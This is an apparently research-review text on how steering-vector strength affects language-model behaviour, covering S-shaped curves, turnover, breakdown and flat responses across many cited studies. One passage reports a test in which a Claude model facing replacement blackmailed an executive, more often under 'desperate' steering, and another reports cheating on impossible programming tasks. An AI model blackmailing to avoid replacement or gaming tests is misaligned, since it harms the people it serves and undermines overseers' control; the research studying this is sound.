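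The predictions for single tokens matched the results well when the team steered middle or late layers. Among the tokens most likely at high strength, most had probabilities that rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the predicted U shape around zero steering strength and leveled off farther out. The curves for whole concepts fit the prediction less consistently. The team describes them as mostly sigmoidal in the main text and reports in the appendix that the prediction was more often true than false.

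Steering early layers produced erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. For some layers and concepts, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a dash or a period, so the output degenerated and the concept's share fell. Lying gave messier curves than joy, which isn't surprising, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on the facts, not on which words it uses. At high strength, the likely tokens for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

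One departure from the S-shape came from the judge model. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured share of evil texts rose early, dipped, and rose again. The judge had classified words such as "cold" and "sad" in the early outputs as evil. Most of the early spike disappeared after the researchers gave the judge examples of gloomy text that should not count. Three judges trained to follow instructions gave similar curves, but a small base model without that training was unreliable as a judge.

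The standard judging prompt also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in incoherent text. Near the top of the S-curve, a string of disconnected happy words would count fully as joy. This scoring is reasonable for testing a theory about word probabilities, but it measures behavioral tendencies poorly, since a high score for lying would not mean that the model deceives anyone.

### The linear representation hypothesis

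The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector in the middle of a network steadily raises the log-odds at the end. Under this hypothesis, neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea draws on older work with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In some embeddings, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

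In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak one, that they represent some features linearly. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, including for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but it is hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another concept or model. The survey also warns that the main mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, just before the logits, whereas most steering takes place in earlier layers.

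Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived the S-shaped curve from the hypothesis. If a logistic classifier can read a concept from the activations, then moving the activations along the concept's direction adds a constant amount to its log-odds per unit of strength. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things, such as statements typical of a psychopath. They computed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the logits, so they needed no judge. For psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, the share of matching answers followed an S between strengths −3 and 3. (They also combined steering with examples in the prompt.)

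They chose that range because behavior changed steadily within it, and the pattern failed at larger strengths. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini, and it typically worked in only one or a few layers. So their results support a local version of the hypothesis, in which the log-odds follow a straight line within a limited region.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the log-probabilities of matched answers, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The log-odds rose linearly at small steering strengths, then gradually leveled off. Softmax can't explain that plateau because it flattens probabilities, not log-odds. Xu and colleagues attribute it to "validity decay," in which strong steering moves the activations away from those the later layers learned to process. Their formula explained more than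 95% of the variation in most settings, but it has nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism. Normalization would also make the log-odds level off eventually.

Behavior can switch suddenly even when the model does not represent the concept as a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. When the team moved the activations along the loop, the answer passed through neighboring days in order. When they moved them in a straight line from one day to another, across the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that were not neighbors. A graph of only the target day's probability could easily look like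 the S expected from a linear concept.

### How much does an S-shaped curve support?

When steering is applied at the last layer, much of the S-shape follows from how token probabilities are calculated. Ignoring normalization, adding any vector, even a random one, changes the log-odds between any two tokens linearly with steering strength. The probability of choosing one token over the other then follows a logistic curve, so an S-shaped curve at this layer is not evidence that the vector represents anything. Steering at a middle layer is a more demanding test because many nonlinear steps follow, and the log-odds might not change linearly.

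Even a clean curve does not identify the model's own representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to the activations barely affect the logits, so an experimenter can add them to a steering vector without changing its effect on behavior. They added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. At strengths from 0 to 3, the curves with and without the addition nearly coincided. The random vectors had length 1, which may be short compared with the steering vectors, so we would expect some agreement. Two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions also led to similar scores, though possibly because neither had much effect.

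We also can't tell from the curve's shape whether an intervention elicited a behavior the model already had or installed a new one. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models and multiplied the resulting weight change by different factors. As with steering vectors, the log-odds followed a straight line, then a bend, then a plateau. Scaling the weight change could plausibly produce the same curve even if the training had created the behavior from nothing.

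In the second theorem, the log-odds of the concept are r + ν(α), where r gives how likely the concept is in the present context before any steering. The theory suggests looking for a disposition in r rather than in the gain ν(α). The gain depends mainly on M, which measures how differently the model treats words in joyful and other contexts. Any model that can predict both kinds of text will have such differences, even if it has no inclination to be joyful itself. Similarly, a model that can predict how villains talk can respond strongly to a vector toward evil while starting from a very low r. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the related criticism that adding a fixed vector ignores how much of the behavior is already present, so the same strength can have different results in different contexts.

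When r is too low to measure by sampling, a researcher could try to estimate it by extending the log-odds line back from higher strengths, but the estimate can be badly wrong. In the three-token example, a straight line through the log-odds at strengths 4 and 6 reaches −5.16 at strength zero, which implies that the concept's starting probability is 0.6%. The true figure is 5.0%.

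## Why can stronger steering weaken or reverse its own effect?

Steering can go too far by overshooting the natural or intended level of a behavior, or by turning over, which means that the effect peaks and then declines as steering gets stronger. Either can happen without the other. Suppose people flatter in 20% of their answers. A model whose flattery rate keeps rising until it reaches 90% has overshot but not turned over. If the rate instead peaks at 15% and then falls, the effect has turned over while still below the human level.

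### Overshoot when a vector replaces a writing task

Psychologists often induce an emotion by asking people to write about a time when they felt it. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested whether a steering vector could replace the writing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct filled in questionnaires in the role of 100 real people, using summaries of their survey data. In some runs it wrote about feeling grateful, or about a morning routine, before rating its gratitude and its "elevation", a feeling of moral uplift, from 1 to 7. In other runs, Fan replaced the writing with a gratitude vector based on texts that human participants had written for the same two tasks.

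| Condition | Gratitude | Elevation | Usable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote about a routine | 3.75 | 3.12 | 100% |
| Wrote about gratitude | 4.85 | 3.70 | 100% |
| No writing, strength 0 | 3.85 | 3.51 | 100% |
| Strength 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 100% |
| Strength 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 100% |
| Strength 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 97% |
| Strength 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 72% |

Gratitude rose at every dose and, at a strength of about 2.7, passed the level that writing produced. Elevation had already reached the level that writing produced at a strength of 1.8, so no single strength reproduces the effect of writing on both. At 2.7, interpolation puts elevation at about 4.8, more than a point above its level after writing. In a second version of the experiment, about lacking control over events, even the lowest strength overshot. Overshoot like this shows only that the vector had a larger effect than the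 writing, not that the model has broken.

The falling share of usable outputs is more worrying. Fan used another model to extract the ratings, retried the failures, and analyzed only outputs with a complete set of ratings. At the highest strength, 28% of the gratitude outputs still failed after a retry, and 23% of those in the other version still failed after up to two.

Such losses can distort a curve in either direction. If the most strongly affected outputs fail first, the remaining outputs understate the effect, and a steady rise can look like a plateau or a fall. They overstate the effect if the least affected outputs fail first. The gratitude average of 6.19 comes from 72 outputs. If the other 28 had all scored 1, the average would be 4.7, and if they had all scored 7, it would be 6.4. The same calculation at strength 3.2 gives a range of 5.6 to 5.8, so the data can't strictly rule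 out a fall between the two highest doses.

### Four causes of turnover

The simplest cause is that the text falls apart. Suppose steering makes a trait more common among coherent answers but also makes coherent answers rarer, and a judge gives credit only to coherent answers that show the trait. These invented numbers show what happens:

| Dose | Coherent answers | Share of those with the trait | Share of all answers that get credit |
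|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| 7 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 99.9% | 4.7% |

The values in the last column rise to a peak and then fall, although each of the other two columns only rises or only falls. With a judge that accepts any word linked to the trait, like the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues used, there might be no peak.

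Stronger steering can also push activations outside the range that the later layers learned to process. Xu and colleagues attributed the flattening of log-odds at high strengths to this. At even higher strengths, the vector may stop producing the behavior, and eventually it overwhelms the prompt's influence on the output. Incoherent text is a likely symptom, but not the only possible one.

Another possibility is that the vector mixes several concepts. Fan's gratitude vector came from texts about kindness and texts about mornings, which a simple classifier could tell apart perfectly by their words alone. Adding the vector therefore promotes a topic and a way of writing along with an emotion. If the topic or the way of writing strengthens faster than the emotion, it will dominate at high doses, just as a word's probability can rise and then fall when steering favors another word more.

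Finally, the model may switch to a different but coherent behavior that the scoring doesn't count. For example, steering toward anger might produce threats at first and open revenge at higher strengths, so a graph of threats alone would rise and then fall.

### Fifty behaviors

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviors included punctuation habits, talking like a pirate, personality traits, deception and imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the answers separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviors, mostly format or style, gained from stronger steering.

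The most natural explanation is that the text breaks down, because a judge is unlikely to recognize Marie Curie in gibberish. This may also explain the exceptions, since incoherent text can still have double spaces between its sentences. But most of the evidence consists of averages, which can't show why any one behavior declined. The judge also treated some answers as missing, including those it would not score, so the averages may have the same kind of bias as Fan's.

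It is also unclear which kinds of behavior start to decline earliest as steering gets stronger. Bas and Novak write that personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower and declined earlier than personas and style cues. Yet in their later comparison of steering with prompting, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits and only 67.1 for personas. The distance between a vector's positive and negative examples didn't help predict success (the correlation was −0.045 across the 50 behaviors).

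The strength at which the effect peaks depends partly on how the experimenter built the vector. When Bas and Novak built a vector for a vegan persona from few examples, the trait score peaked at a low strength. With more examples, the score kept rising at higher strengths. A vector built from few examples probably contains more random noise, which disturbs the model without adding to the trait.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, saw a similar dependence on the choice of vector in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model ten statements, half of them typical of extraverts, and asked it to choose five that fitted its persona. A vector based on average activations over the prompt shifted the choices consistently in one direction as the strength rose, while one based on average activations over the model's answers did so less reliably. Outputs were coherent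 only between strengths of −0.4 and 0.4. Since the model was the same in each case, a reversal with one vector is weak evidence about the model's dispositions.

### Three patterns in a 35-billion-parameter model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B toward five traits. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. For each trait, Yap trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to recognize the trait from the model's activations, then converted the probe's weights into a steering vector. The autonomy vector had these effects:

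| Strength | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Independent action rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, and the deference vector gave a similar curve. At strength 5 the model does nothing, and because a question to the user counts as a tool call, it asks no questions either. It would therefore get a perfect score on Yap's simplest measure of autonomy, which requires only that the model never ask the user for help.

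Steering with the vector for eagerness to use tools made the model less likely to call a tool at strengths 1 and 2, but more likely at strength 3. The share of tasks with no tool call went from 38% without steering to 52% at strength 1, 58% at strength 2 and 26% at strength 3. At strength 3 the model made about three times as many calls as it did without steering, and 88% of them were web searches. Yap interprets this as a new stable behavior that appears at strengths above the range where the output format breaks down. That may be right, but only one of the tested strengths shows the new behavior.

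The dip also depends on the measure. Tool calls other than questions to the user rose at every step, from 0.30 per task to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Among tasks with at least one call of any kind, the average number of calls also rose, from about 2.2 to 3.1, 4.3 and 5.8. The dip was in the share of tasks where the model made any call. Yap's graph has a different shape because it plots Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's d fell from 0.63 at strength 2 to 0.39 at strength 3, even though the difference in means tripled, because the number of calls became far more variable.

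The vectors for persistence and risk calibration produced only suppression. The model asked the user fewer questions, and no other action took their place.

Neither the probe's accuracy nor the vector's size predicted which pattern would appear. The probes for tool use and risk calibration explained 79.2% and 79.5% of the variation in their traits. Their vectors had similar lengths and acted on the same layer, yet one caused a jump and the other only suppression. The deference vector ended all tool calls when the push was 10.2 times the typical size of the activations. With the tool-use vector, the model still made calls in 74% of tasks at a push of 12.8 times that size, although that vector acted on a different layer.

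### From blackmail to open revenge

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that weakens or reverses under stronger steering, apparently because the model's behavior really changes. The Anthropic team built vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested an early version of the model as a fictional company's email assistant. In the test, the model learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% with the "desperate" vector at strength 0.05, meaning 5% of the typical size of the activations, and to 66% when the model was steered away from "calm" by the same amount. Steering toward "calm" or away from "desperate" lowered the rate to zero.

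With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then became less common. In transcripts at strength 0.1, the model instead emailed the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage over the executive. Steering away from "calm" at strength 0.1 often had the same result.

Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning, but its messages were still fluent and aimed at the same man. Counting all harmful uses of the affair, not just blackmail, would show whether the model's overall tendency to exploit it kept rising with anger. Steering this strong also doesn't always prevent the model from carrying out a plan. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to 0.1.

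### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used steering to test whether models can report on their own internal states. The experimenter adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. To succeed, the model must notice the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best.

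On unrelated yes-or-no questions, the model mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength rose, until its answers became incoherent. So the concept can keep gaining influence at strengths where the model reports it accurately less often. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reproduced the 20% success rate in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content, and often guess common words such as "apple". Detection and naming could therefore have different dose-response curves.

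*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects steering and found "gate" features that push its answer toward "no". These features are most active without steering and become less active as the experimenter adds or subtracts more of a concept vector, so their activity forms an upside-down V around zero. Many other features become steadily more active as the dose increases, and they suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their unsteered values during steering reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

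A curve can therefore reverse direction at zero because of a working mechanism, without any damage to the model. The gates respond more to the size of the push than to its direction. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the vector from one concept to the other and its exact opposite, so reversing a steering vector doesn't always reverse its effect.

### Choosing the dose in advance

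Some researchers try to keep stronger steering from weakening or reversing the effect by setting a maximum dose before the main experiment. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven open models with a vector for positive or negative emotional states while the models processed passages about one of two fictional zones. They then switched the steering off and asked each model which zone it would continue in.

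Berg and Kaiser required a dose to pass two tests. The coherence test required at least 75% of the steered passages to pass an automatic check for very short answers, repeated phrases and a narrow vocabulary. The arrival test required the steering to change what the model wrote. To check this, they fed the steered passages back into the model without steering and tested whether the activations had shifted in the intended emotional direction, with a t-statistic of at least 2. The full dose was the strongest one at which both positive and negative steering passed both tests. If steering in one direction never passed the arrival test, they used the strongest coherent dose. Full doses ranged from 0.15 of the typical activation size in Gemma-3-27B to 0.70 in Mistral-Small-24B.

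This procedure is sensible, partly because neither test involves the choice between zones, so the researchers could not pick the dose with the largest effect on that choice. But the coherence check is crude, because a fluent answer on the wrong subject would pass and up to a quarter of the passages are allowed to fail. Setting a maximum dose also leaves out whatever happens at higher doses.

Even below this maximum, the effect on Gemma's choices shrank at the largest doses. Incoherent writing can't be the reason, because in this version of the experiment the passages were the same at every dose and the steering was off when the model chose. The steering seems to have disturbed the model in a general way, since Gemma tended to avoid whichever zone was steered, regardless of the emotion, and recalled the passages less accurately after stronger steering.

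### Telling breakdown from a change of behavior

Researchers should score coherence separately at every dose and keep unusable outputs in the count. Scoring relevance also helps, because a fluent answer can ignore the question. In Bas and Novak's study, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models given ordinary prompts. Indirect signs of breakdown can be misleading. Yap treated a task with no tool call as a sign of incoherence, but the unsteered model made no calls in 38% of tasks, and many of those answers may have been sensible.

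Researchers also need to read the outputs on both sides of the peak. Without the transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues could have mistaken the fall in blackmail for a return to good behavior. Once researchers have identified the new behavior, they can give it its own category and rescore the outputs at every dose. If the new behavior becomes more common as the old one becomes rarer, and coherence holds steady, the model has probably switched from one to the other.

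Steering with random directions of equal size measures how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool for removing the steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and about 7% under random directions. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it noticed only 9 in 100.

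If steering along random directions produces the same turnover, general disturbance is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the turnover is specific to the vector, but it may still be a breakdown, because some meaningful directions could be unusually damaging. Vectors for unrelated concepts are another useful control. Berg and Kaiser tested vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, at the same size as their emotion vector. Some of these shifted the choice the same way whether they were added or subtracted, which suggests that the model was reacting to the steering itself rather than to the concept.

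## Does a weak response to steering mean a weak disposition?

Steering toward dishonesty may change one model much less than another even if the first is no more honest. The less responsive model may only need a larger dose, the vector may suit it badly, or half of its answers may have moved toward honesty and canceled out the shift in the others.

### What the slope leaves out

Researchers often summarize a steering curve by its slope. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, called this slope "steerability" and measured it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait or opinion. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured the log-odds of the answer that showed the behavior against the other answer, and averaged these log-odds over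 the questions. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these averages.

Using log-odds keeps the flat ends of the logistic curve from distorting the slope, but the slope measures only how fast the log-odds change with dose. In the formula a + b × dose, the slope estimates b, while a is the model's tendency without steering. A model that almost never lies and one that almost always does can therefore have the same steerability toward lying. Tan and colleagues also found that steerability depended mostly on the dataset, since behaviors easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, so a low steerability score is weak evidence about any particular model.

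The average also obscures large differences between questions. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning steering pushed the answer away from the intended behavior. Some datasets had two separate clusters of questions. If half of the questions had a slope of 3 and the other half −3, the average curve would be flat even though steering strongly affected every answer.

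Some of this variation came from the answer format. In the training examples, the answer that showed the behavior was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, steering generally worked better when the intended answer was "Yes", and in some datasets it worked better toward one letter than the other.

### Two predictors of steerability

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind. At strength 1, about a third of the answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This count includes even tiny shifts, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers flipped. The worst datasets did no better than we would expect from a vector unrelated to the behavior, which should move about half of the answers each way.

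Two properties of the training examples predicted how well steering worked. The first is directional agreement. Each example gives one difference, the activations with the matching answer minus those with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For instance, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and so do (3, 4) and (−1, −4). Both differences in the first pair point almost the same way as (1, 0), but (−1, −4) points partly against it, so the second pair has lower agreement.

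The other predictor is separability, the distance between the means of the two groups of activations along the vector, divided by the groups' standard deviation. Groups whose means are 2 units apart hardly overlap if the standard deviation is 0.5, but overlap heavily if it is 2. When either predictor was high, steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way. Researchers can compute both before steering, so a flat curve from a vector with low scores should not surprise them. The evidence comes only from one model and multiple-choice questions.

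*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same datasets, tested whether the vectors needed more data. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so more examples of the same kind would have changed the vector little. Braun also found that even in a dataset that steered poorly, other directions separated the two groups of activations with little or no overlap. This would suggest that the model distinguishes the two answers but the steering vector doesn't capture the distinction.

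That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Braun fitted these directions and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, enough for some direction to separate almost any two groups of 500, even if the labels are random. Separation on new examples would be much more convincing.

### Lower potency or lower efficacy

Even a good vector can produce a weak response at a particular dose for two quite different reasons. A standard formula from pharmacology shows why:

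effect = Emax × d / (d + ED50).

Here d is the dose, Emax is the efficacy, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of Emax, so a high ED50 means low potency. Suppose a vector raises the rate of flattery with an Emax of 80 percentage points and an ED50 of 2. The table compares this baseline with one case where the ED50 is 4 and another where the Emax is 48. Percentages in brackets are shares of the baseline effect.

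| Dose | Baseline | Lower potency (ED50 = 4) | Lower efficacy (Emax = 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 16.0 (60%) | 16.0 (60%) |
| 4 | 53.3 | 40.0 (75%) | 32.0 (60%) |
| 20 | 72.7 | 66.7 (92%) | 43.6 (60%) |

Lower potency and lower efficacy look the same at dose 1. At dose 20, the low-potency setting has nearly caught up, while the low-efficacy setting is still at 60%. The slope near dose zero doesn't distinguish them either, because it equals Emax divided by ED50, so halving Emax reduces it as much as doubling ED50.

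This matters when developers test a vector in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that works through a task with tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six open models to refuse requests more often or less often. Each model received the same 200 requests as plain chat and inside an agent prompt with dummy tools. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results and compared the midpoints, which correspond to the ED50. In six of the eight combinations of model and goal, the midpoints fell within a usable range of doses.

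| Model | Goal of steering | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |

The models usually responded to smaller doses in the agent setting than in chat, but Llama needed a larger one, and the change in Qwen2.5-3B was too small to distinguish from zero. Pinto's earlier work had summarized each model by a single ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, this ratio was 10 at one dose and 0.84 at another. In all five combinations that Pinto checked, the agent setting seemed to strengthen steering at some doses (a ratio above 1) and weaken it at others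 (a ratio below 1). Llama at dose 9 and Qwen2.5-7B at dose 53 had almost the same ratio, 1.00 and 1.04, though their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

The plateaus of the fitted curves agreed to within 0.013 between chat and agent, but Pinto does not conclude from this that only potency had changed. If a model refuses 90% of requests in chat and 40% as an agent, and steering brings both rates to zero, the plateaus match even though refusals fell by 90 points in chat and 40 as an agent.

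Some of the shifts are also uncertain. Llama's shift is no longer clearly different from zero under a stricter rule that drops the highest doses. The agent format was also not the only difference between the settings, because only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance. Activation size explains little of the shift, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. Activations were 9 to 14% smaller in the agent setting, which made each dose relatively stronger, but that model's midpoint for reducing refusal fell by 64%.

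One of the excluded combinations shows how a fitted potency can be wrong. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal in the agent setting, the response reached 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to about zero at dose 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downward with its midpoint at 37.1, which implied a large loss of potency compared with chat. But the doses at which the observed responses first passed the halfway level implied a small gain.

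Even a correctly estimated midpoint doesn't measure the disposition by itself. On the logistic curve, the midpoint is −a/b, where a is the model's starting log-odds and b is its sensitivity to the dose, so it depends on both, as Pinto accepts.

### Readable but not steerable

A dose-response curve may be flat because the model has no disposition to bring out, but it may also be flat because the vector is poor, the layer is wrong, or the model does not store the concept along a single direction. A strong disposition can also flatten the curve, since a model that already shows a behavior in 97% of its answers has little room to show it more often.

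In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found flat curves across six sizes of Pythia model, each tested at eight points in training. Probes could decode the correct answer from the activations almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, steering along the probes' directions had an effect indistinguishable from that of steering along random directions of the same length. Steering significantly helped in one of the remaining five and hurt in four, all early in training. About two of 48 comparisons would reach significance by chance.

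Xun concludes that models represent information well before their outputs depend on it, and argues that since the curves were flat at every strength tested, the doses were not too small. But a curve can also be flat because all the doses are small. At strength 1, the largest effect in any of the 48 combinations was 0.016 logits, and in the two largest models an effect of that size was smaller than the measurement noise. A comparison with random directions can't rule out doses that were too small, since random directions would also have little effect at small doses.

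A probe may also succeed by detecting something that has little to do with a disposition. In Tayebi Arasteh (2026), *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, probes could partly tell how well supported a medical claim was from the activations of all 22 models tested, but the models did no better than chance when asked to grade the evidence. Much of the signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to other topics. The words of a prompt affect the activations whether or not the model is disposed to act on them.

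The best direction for reading a concept can also be a poor direction for changing it. For example, an activation might have two numbers, where the first is a truth signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so the steering vector is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction therefore puts part of the change into the second number, which contains only noise.

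Sadeghi and Becker (2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) tested this in three models. They built a series of directions ranging from a noise-correcting probe to the difference between averages. To compare them fairly, they chose doses that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages for truthfulness, and about the same effect for sentiment. A loss of this size would weaken a response without flattening it, so the choice of direction alone probably doesn't explain Xun's results.

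### Similar choices, different responses

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) compared steering with ordinary behavior in the base version of Qwen2.5 and the version trained to follow instructions. They gave these and two other models 144 simple two-player games and defined the incentive as the expected payoff advantage of one action when the opponent picks at random. The two Qwen2.5 versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 presentations, and the incentive was about equally easy to read from the activations of both.

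Ferraz and colleagues then strengthened the incentive signal. In all nine games where one action is better whatever the opponent does, this shifted both models toward that action, but the effect was about four times larger in the instruction-trained model (0.236 against 0.060). The two models nearly always chose the same action, though the steering results alone might suggest that the base model was much less inclined to follow incentives. They did differ in confidence, since without steering the average preference for the better action was 0.65 in the base model and 0.97 in the instruction-trained model.

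The base model also shows that steering can work on a signal the model hardly uses. Its choices had no detectable link to the internal signal beyond what the payoffs predicted, but amplifying the signal still shifted them. Ferraz and colleagues therefore distinguish whether information is available in the activations, whether the model ordinarily uses it, and whether changing it can change the choice, which is the only one of the three that steering tests.

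### How an answer letter can hide an effect

The incentive vector might have promoted an answer letter rather than the better action. Ferraz and colleagues removed the part of the vector aligned with the letters and presented each game in four formats to balance the labels. Removing that part eliminated the effect at layer 79, near the output, but left most of it at layer 65. A researcher who had tested only layer 79 would have found no effect after this correction.

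Balancing the labels prevents a push toward "A" from being mistaken for a strategic preference, but it can also hide a real preference at high doses. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of the better action and 5 to the log-odds of answering "A", starting from an even chance. When "A" is the better action, its log-odds are 6 and the model chooses it 99.8% of the time. When "B" is better, its log-odds are −4 and the model chooses it 1.8% of the time. The average is 51%, which looks like no effect. Without the push toward "A", the model would choose the better action 73% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1, the true effect. Plotting each answer format separately would also expose the problem.

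### When a flat curve counts as evidence

A flat curve means little without a positive control, a case where the same procedure should find an effect and does. Pinto tested a vector in the agent setting only if it had changed refusal in chat by at least 25 points, so a useless vector could not have caused a flat agent curve. The rule also required the vector to beat random directions, but the code never checked this. For latent dispositions, a better positive control would be a model deliberately trained to have the hidden behavior, like those of Kane and colleagues. If vectors built the same way change that model's behavior but not that of the model under investigation, the method is a less likely explanation for the difference.

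Showing that a steering vector outperforms random directions of the same length at the usual 5% significance level takes at least 19 random directions. With only five, a vector no better than random would still outperform all five one time in six.

A weak response to steering may mean that the model strongly favors another answer, even if it has some tendency toward the behavior. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward saying "I don't know" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that changed when the model tried again, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. Among wrong answers that the model repeated consistently, steering raised the rate by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

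Researchers also need to try steering at a range of layers. Tan and colleagues tested every layer on separate data, found that the best one hardly varied between datasets, and used it for all of them. That is reasonable for comparing many behaviors, but when a behavior gives a flat curve, researchers should search for its best layer separately. Testing more layers creates more chances for a false positive, so a flat result at all of them is more convincing.

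Finally, the doses have to suit the model. Pinto's highest doses for the other models were between 13 and 77, while Gemma's midpoint in chat was 2,320, so the other models' doses would probably have produced a flat line on Gemma. Dividing the midpoints by the typical length of each model's activations reduced the spread between models from 479-fold to 22-fold, so scaling doses this way removes most of the problem but not all of it. It also helps to raise the dose until the model's predictions on unrelated text change measurably. If the target behavior still hasn't changed by then, the dose was probably not too small.

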